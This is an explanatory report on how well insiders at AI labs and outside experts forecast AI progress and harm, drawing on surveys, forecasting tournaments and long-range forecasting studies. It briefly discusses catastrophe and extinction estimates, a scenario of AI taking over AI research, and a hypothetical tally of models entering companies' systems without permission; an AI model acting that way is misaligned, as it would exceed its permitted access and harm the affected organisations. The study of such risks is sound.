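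*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by MIT and the University of Queensland, covered many more kinds of harm. In it, 272 experts rated 24 domains of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, which fell to 12% if governments and companies make pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

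"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 18 risks overlap, so one can't add up their probabilities to get the chance of at least one catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously and reported them only for the panel as a whole, so their results don't compare employers. Anyone with two years' experience at an AI research lab could qualify for the panel, as could many people in government, universities and think tanks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, mentions risk managers at large companies, staff of government safety institutes, academics and policymakers. Many of the experts are also named as authors, and their listed employers include IBM, Cisco and an Australian bank but no developer of frontier models,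 although dozens describe themselves only as independent.

The method would also have made differences between employers harder to find. The experts answered three times between September and November 2025, and between rounds they could revise their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. This can correct misunderstandings, but it can also pull people's answers towards the group's. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. Splitting so few people by employer would leave groups too small to detect any but very large differences.

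Outsiders' forecasts can be biased too. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may worry most about the risk they study. People whose careers depend on a danger being taken seriously have a stake in the answer, as do people launching a product. If industry staff gave lower estimates than this panel, we couldn't tell from the gap alone which group was less accurate.

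In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of people who build or study AI, and 2,778 researchers responded. The median answer to one question was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates must have pulled the average up. These headline figures combine researchers in companies and universities.

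The AI Impacts sample may not represent the field well, either. Most of the about 20,000 researchers invited didn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused, objecting that the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

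Definitions vary too much between surveys to compare one survey's figure for insiders with another's figure for outsiders.

| Who answered | What had to happen | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT and Queensland panel, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% (median) |
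| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |

### When people say where they work

An informal 2021 survey did record respondents' employers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

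On one question in a survey about existential risk from AI, the OpenAI staff who answered gave an average of about 21%. Five people from MIRI averaged 80%, while respondents who named another employer, including OpenAI, averaged 27.8%, according to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, an online discussion of the results. The gap was similar on the other question, about the harm from doing too little technical safety research, with averages of 70% at MIRI and about 19% elsewhere.

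OpenAI's staff were therefore fairly close to most of the outsiders, and MIRI was the exception. Including MIRI's five people raises the average among those who named an employer from 28% to about 37%. So whether insiders look unusually optimistic can depend on which outsiders you compare them with.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Only 22 people named an employer other than MIRI, and they were divided between OpenAI and three outside organisations. Nobody said they worked at DeepMind. Another 17 people didn't name an employer, and their average estimate was about 45%. If some of them were worried OpenAI staff who preferred not to say where they worked, the OpenAI average is too low. Bensinger also chose people who worked on long-term risk, which leaves out most staff responsible for products.

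A more recent study separates researchers at frontier labs from other researchers, though it is small and uses interviews instead of numerical forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews mainly covered the risk that AI systems will automate AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster.

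Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the lab researchers took the possibility seriously and said they regularly discussed it at work. Academics were more sceptical and made up most of those who saw little danger. One would expect the opposite if having a stake in AI always made people play down its risks.

This is partly because academics who doubt that AI can automate research have little reason to fear what happens when it does. Lab staff were more likely to see a clear path to that automation. We can't tell from the interviews whether insiders who expect very capable AI worry less about its consequences than outsiders who expect the same.

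How worried people sound may also depend on what their audience wants to hear. One lab researcher said the company's leaders brought up these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. An academic said people who raise such ideas at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If people lean towards their audience's views, as some did in Tetlock's experiments, lab researchers could sound more worried, and academics less worried, than they would without an audience.

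However, leaders can welcome concern about AI in general more easily than concern about next month's release. Field and colleagues didn't ask anyone to estimate the danger of a model that their own team was about to release. They interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and found some of them through their professional network. Former lab staff would be a particularly useful comparison because they know the technology and no longer answer for releases, but four interviews with them are too few.

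### What company leaders say in public

Leaders' public statements are poor evidence of what their staff think. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. On average, LEAP's experts gave only a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, and its industry professionals generally agreed with the other experts. (The experts' capability forecasts have since proved too slow and company leaders' slightly too optimistic, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).)

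Lab leaders can also sound more worried than the average researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Few people are more accountable for shipping AI than the head of a lab, so at first sight this counts against the claim.

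But a leader risks much less by giving a figure like this than the invented researcher would by putting a similar one in a safety assessment. The leader's figure doesn't concern a particular model or release date, and nobody will score it soon. It may even help the company by making its technology sound powerful or its leaders sound responsible. A leader who thinks the risk is high can also keep building. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has suggested that he takes part because he thinks the race would go on without him.

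A more useful test of whether accountability for delivery distorts forecasts would be to compare danger estimates for a particular release from people accountable for it with those from equally well-informed people who aren't.

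## Whose forecasts about AI have come closer?

On the questions that have resolved, company leaders slightly overestimated how fast AI would advance, and nearly everyone else underestimated it. The leaders seem to have come closest, which counts against the idea that insiders forecast everything worse than outsiders. But nearly all of these questions were about capability or revenue over a year or two, and hardly any were about harm, where a stake in the product should distort forecasts most.

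### Eighteen months of surprises

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. They cover FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems; LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems; and the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%.

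| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| A time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Models got there in April 2026 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
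| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

On both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. But AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd notes. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

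LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. They answered the survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

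That miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them. A test this small can make progress look more sudden than it was, but the experts still expected progress to be much slower.

The misses also aren't independent of each other. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so people who had expected it to continue looked good on maths, programming and revenue all at once. The same people could have come last if progress had slowed. Eighteen months of results may therefore amount to only a few separate tests of forecasting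 skill.

Forecasters were too slow about some things, but most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion a year in revenue for frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Choosing which predictions to count

Most of LEAP's experts work outside the industry, so their errors don't show how lab researchers did. The leaders are the only insiders Todd ranks separately. Their record is interesting because they are among the people most accountable for delivery, but few of them do the detailed work of assessing a model's risks.

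The leaders' record is also harder to score than the panel's. LEAP's members gave numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas leaders mostly make remarks in interviews and at conferences. In April 2025, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). He also said "probably" in the same sentence, so it is hard to say what would count as a miss.

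Todd's assessment of the leaders is informal and fairly generous. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. At the slow end, events took three times as long as the leaders predicted. That is an error of only a year on a six-month forecast, but the same proportional error on a ten-year forecast would be 20 years.

Anyone scoring leaders also has to decide which remarks to include, and that choice can change the result. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), collects what it calls the loudest public predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five, and AI Forecast Ledger counted only one as correct. The misses included three by company leaders:

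- Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write
- OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The one successful forecast came from an outsider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Attention-getting predictions are probably bolder than the typical view inside a lab, so this list is likely to make leaders look like worse forecasters than they are. The results also depend on whether one counts repeated predictions. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, then "next year for sure".

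### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months and might be "writing essentially all of the code" within 12 months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprints both statements from a Business Insider report. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

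Whether he was right depends on what "the code" means. If he meant software in general, he missed the first deadline. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded this after six months, but noted that the share of code written by AI would be extremely hard to measure across many industries. For comparison, Google's chief executive had said in late 2024 that AI produced over 25% of the company's new code.

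A year before the second deadline, the blogger behind Daring Fireball, a technology blog, saved the quotation, expecting the prediction to look funny in hindsight. When the deadline arrived, he instead guessed that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code.

If Amodei meant his own company's code, he may have come closer. He could see Anthropic's models and engineers, so he had good evidence about what AI was about to do there, but much less about how quickly banks and hospitals would change how they write software. An insider can easily mistake change at his own company for change everywhere. But Anthropic also sells AI for programming, and a prediction that AI will soon write nearly all code is good advertising. We would expect an error in the same direction from inside knowledge, salesmanship or motivated reasoning, so we can't tell from the error which was responsible.

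A more formal company forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, will resolve soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, as well as most scientific work that people can do remotely. The forecast will be a fairer test than a remark at a public event, though people will probably argue about what counts as powerful AI.

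### People who expected fast progress without a product to sell

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors have since graded it themselves. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something that the scenario put ten months away would take

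10 ÷ 0.65 = about 15 months.

By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The scenario's timeline was too fast in some areas and too slow in others. It had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

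On the latest evidence, the scenario looks accurate about revenue and the speed of research, but inaccurate about how much real work a model can reliably do alone. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. However, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task their models can complete 80% of the time. The lengths in the original scenario were over 100 times greater.

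Like the leaders' forecasts, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, even though its authors consider rapid progress dangerous and have no model to sell. Delivery accountability therefore isn't needed to explain the leaders' errors. People who watch AI closely may just expect a bit too much of it in the short run. *AI 2027* may also have been too fast partly because it described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts.

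A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, allows a cleaner comparison because everyone answered the same questions. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 respondents forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave a more than 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

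| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good, especially given how low some of the scores were at the start, but they were partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and those made after it were slightly too high, so the overall median was almost exactly right.

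The same people badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some, but not most, of the error. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth at the top of many respondents' range would have given only $19.2 billion.

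Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Good calibration on one kind of AI question evidently didn't ensure good calibration on another, even over the same year. That is a reason not to assume that someone who forecasts benchmarks well will forecast harm well.

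Accuracy in one year doesn't guarantee accuracy in the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made new forecasts in January 2026. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She had joined METR by then, so she was closer to the evidence than most outsiders.

### Dangerous capabilities

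The AI Digest survey also covered the risk levels in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Respondents gave a probability that OpenAI would raise each level during 2025.

| Risk area | Possible change | Median probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
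| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier scores for the three resolved questions are 0.32, 0.245 and 0.98. They average about 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 for always answering 50%. The forecasters did no better than guessing on these questions, after doing well on most of the benchmarks, but three questions are far too few to show that they can't forecast risk.

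The biological question accounts for most of the bad score. A model would reach the high level if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued against the first possibility and were probably right. They also doubted that a model would meet the second condition, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 has since met it.

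OpenAI sets the risk levels that decided these questions, so the respondents were partly forecasting what a company would admit about its own product. Some expected OpenAI to avoid raising a level, and Epoch AI thinks they overrated its incentive to avoid this. OpenAI raised all three of the levels that it kept, which counts against the idea that labs never report unwelcome findings. This doesn't show that OpenAI raised them promptly, because a question would have resolved the same way if a model had crossed a threshold in February and the company had acknowledged it in November.

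Other outsiders also underestimated AI's biological capabilities. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, superforecasters and biology experts estimated how much AI models could help people with dangerous work. According to Epoch AI's summary, both groups drastically underestimated this help.

This counts against the strong version of the claim, that insiders forecast long-range risks worse than outsiders do. Most of these people presumably had no model to release, but they still underestimated the danger of AI, at least in this respect. The biologists knew biology well but probably knew less about the latest models. A lab researcher who had seen the test results could have corrected them, even if she was too optimistic about the safeguards. People can underestimate risk because they don't know what models can do or because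 they have a stake in releasing them, and outsiders are more likely to lack that knowledge.

### Almost no harm forecasts have resolved

None of these results shows whether insiders underrate harm. The biological study and OpenAI's risk levels concern what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone was hurt. A person could forecast both perfectly and still badly misjudge how often criminals would use the model or whether safeguards would stop them.

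No published results seem to score insiders and outsiders separately on actual harm from AI. LEAP's question about a major harm event runs until 2050. Several of the important risk forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The most relevant resolved question in the AI Digest survey was about public worry. Respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the result was about 0.6%. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected people to become much more worried about jobs and AI safety. Their overestimate of public worry is weak evidence that they also overestimated the danger.

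A lab could quickly check forecasts of smaller, more common harms. It could ask its staff how many times in the next year its models will enter a real company's systems without permission, or how many accounts it will close for fraud. It could then compare the answers of people responsible for a release with those of equally well-informed colleagues who aren't. The lab would need to define these counts carefully, because a more thorough search of its records will find more incidents.

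Catastrophes are much harder to use for scoring, and a short record can reward the wrong person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true chance of a particular AI disaster is 5% a year. An outsider says 5%, while an insider with a stake in the release says 1%. In a year without a disaster, their Brier scores are

outsider: 2 × 0.05² = 0.005

insider: 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002.

The insider, who understated the danger, scores better in every quiet year. The chance of five quiet years in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so that is roughly the insider's chance of having the better record after five years.

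## What can short-range accuracy tell us about risks decades away?

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far been little help in deciding whose estimates of distant AI risk to trust. The main attempt to link short-range accuracy to those estimates found no relationship. A smaller study found that specialists can forecast with skill as far as 25 years ahead, but on only one of its two topics.

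It is hard to hold people accountable for distant forecasts. Suppose a researcher estimates a 4% chance that her model will cause serious harm within ten years. By then, she and her manager may both have left. If no harm has occurred, 4% will seem reasonable, but 20% would too, because harm was unlikely under either forecast. A forecast of 20% might also have led the lab to add safeguards that prevented the harm, making a good warning look like a false alarm.

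For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear what counts as one. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 is clearer, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

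Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a miss by someone who was 55% sure looks the same as a miss by someone who was 95% sure. Few of the exercises had a simple benchmark, such as continuing the existing trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Forecasters have little reason to be careful if they expect nobody to check their forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever did.

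### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best direct evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. Some participants specialised in the topic, and the others were highly educated generalists.

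| Topic and time span | Specialists | Generalists | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On this version of the Brier score, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The benchmark is the score a forecaster would get by predicting, for every case, the average rate at which such changes later happened. Nobody could have known that rate at the time.

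Specialists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists did. They gave the countries that acquired them an average 25-year probability of 72%, compared with the generalists' 52%, and they also gave lower probabilities to the countries that didn't. Specialising made no detectable difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

Accuracy fell with time on both topics, but errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), estimates how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. Between the five-year and 25-year forecasts, this rate fell from 98% to 97% for nuclear specialists, from 93% to 89% for generalists, and from 86% to 75% on borders.

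This is probably because countries get nuclear weapons in a fairly regular way. They need the technology, the money, and leaders who think a bomb is worth the sanctions. Borders, however, change for many different local reasons. Forecasting AI capabilities may be more like forecasting nuclear proliferation, while forecasting harm from AI may be more like forecasting border changes, because harm depends on how criminals, companies and governments behave. If so, lab researchers' knowledge would help them least in forecasting harm, which is what matters most here.

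The nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the generalists did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate danger, because danger makes their field look important. The result is a small piece of evidence against assuming that people who work on AI safety must overstate the risks.

The study is weak evidence about AI. Only four of the 1988 participants were nuclear specialists. People spent about a minute on each country, and the probability scale had ten-point steps, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. They didn't compare people who had a stake in the outcome with those who didn't.

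One of their findings does suggest how a good short-range forecaster could go wrong over decades. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the annual risk is constant, the hypothetical researcher's 20% risk over ten years corresponds to about 2.2% a year. Most participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their estimates for later dates by less than a constant annual risk would imply. A lab researcher could likewise be right that the risk is 2.2% next year and still put the ten-year risk at 5%.

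### The war that didn't happen

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, history ran only once, so we can't tell whether the true risk was tiny or was 5% a year and the world was lucky. Similarly, if a lab researcher has given low estimates of catastrophe through several quiet years, we can't tell whether the estimates were accurate or the researcher was lucky.

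The specialists' record also doesn't help much with the years ahead, because their 50-year and 100-year forecasts are almost the same as everyone else's.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of catastrophes logarithmically, which penalises people much more than the Brier score does for dismissing something that then happens. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 5% get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but their logarithmic penalties are −ln(0.01) = 4.6 and −ln(0.05) = 3.0. However, logarithmic scoring still favours the lower estimate in every year without a disaster.

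### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

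The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they ran little risk of embarrassing feedback on distant questions.

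If that is right, people can reason badly about distant risks even if they have no product to ship. Accountability for delivery might still make lab researchers worse at forecasting those risks, but outsiders wouldn't be a neutral standard for comparison.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI, giving an average probability of 25% to four results that AI systems achieved, compared with the superforecasters' 10%. But they did worse on climate technology, expecting machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

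The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture, so the AI result alone doesn't show that specialists judge their own technology better.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people with better short-range records held different views on long-range risk. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and estimates of various risks by 2100, including AI catastrophe, were all close to zero.

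This result has limits too. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. A score based on 38 questions also contains a good deal of luck, which tends to hide real relationships. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. And most participants were good forecasters (a sample of educated members of the public did far worse), so there was less variation in skill to study.

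One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will be some evidence of who understood AI progress, but not of who was right about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups jointly looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

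Even a very informative answer might not bring the two groups into agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something happens by 2030 that both groups consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each group should then multiply its odds by ten. The worried group's probability rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 71% (10 to 4), and the sceptics' rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%. Both groups have reasoned correctly, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of about 60.

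### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some researchers have tried to score distant forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that don't communicate. Forecasters earn more the closer their estimates are to the other team's median.

Suppose the other team's median estimate for a disaster this century is 10%. Someone who answered 8% gets a penalty of (8 − 10)² = 4, and someone who answered 2% gets (2 − 10)² = 64. Both can learn their scores the same day. If the members of each team expect the other team to research the question honestly, their best guess about its answer should be close to their best guess about the truth.

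The obvious objection is that this method rewards forecasters for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If all three answer zero without doing any research, they agree perfectly and all win the prize. Answering zero is no longer safe if all three know that at least one of them will do the research.

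Private knowledge causes a harder problem. If the invented researcher believes 20% but expects the other team to say 10%, she gets the best score by writing 10%. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team somebody will probably find any useful fact. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But no outsider can find a lab's confidential test results, however large the team is, so reciprocal scoring against outsiders would reward lab researchers for ignoring the information that makes their forecasts valuable.

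Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar quantities less than four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's uncertainty, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better. So rewarding people for matching superforecasters can produce accurate forecasts, at least when the answer is a few weeks away and good data are easy to find.

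Their second study shows more clearly that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the forecasters also estimated total COVID-19 deaths. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September 2021, almost 317,000 people had already died that year.

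This shows that skilled people scored for agreement can be confident and badly mistaken when forecasting only a year ahead. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though on average the difference was small. The ranking of policies may still have been right, and some later research supports parts of it.

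The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but that it is unclear whether they are also accurate on long-range ones. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't yet show whose forecasts of distant risk are right, and it might make a well-informed insider look wrong.

No set of scored forecasts yet shows whether lab staff are worse than other people at forecasting risks decades away. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress also doesn't show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong. Even if a lab recorded its staff's ten-year risk forecasts today, the last of them wouldn't resolve until 2036.

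## How have labs' own risk judgements fared under outside review?

A reviewer who sees the evidence behind a lab's risk judgement can check that judgement without waiting decades for the outcome. The best-documented case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In November 2026 METR, which measures models' time horizons, concluded that the company had publicly understated the acceleration, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models had been low. Some outsiders had expected much less acceleration than Anthropic reported.

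### What counts as crossing the threshold

If AI speeds up AI research, every other danger from AI could arrive sooner, so Anthropic has a risk threshold for it. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

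- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

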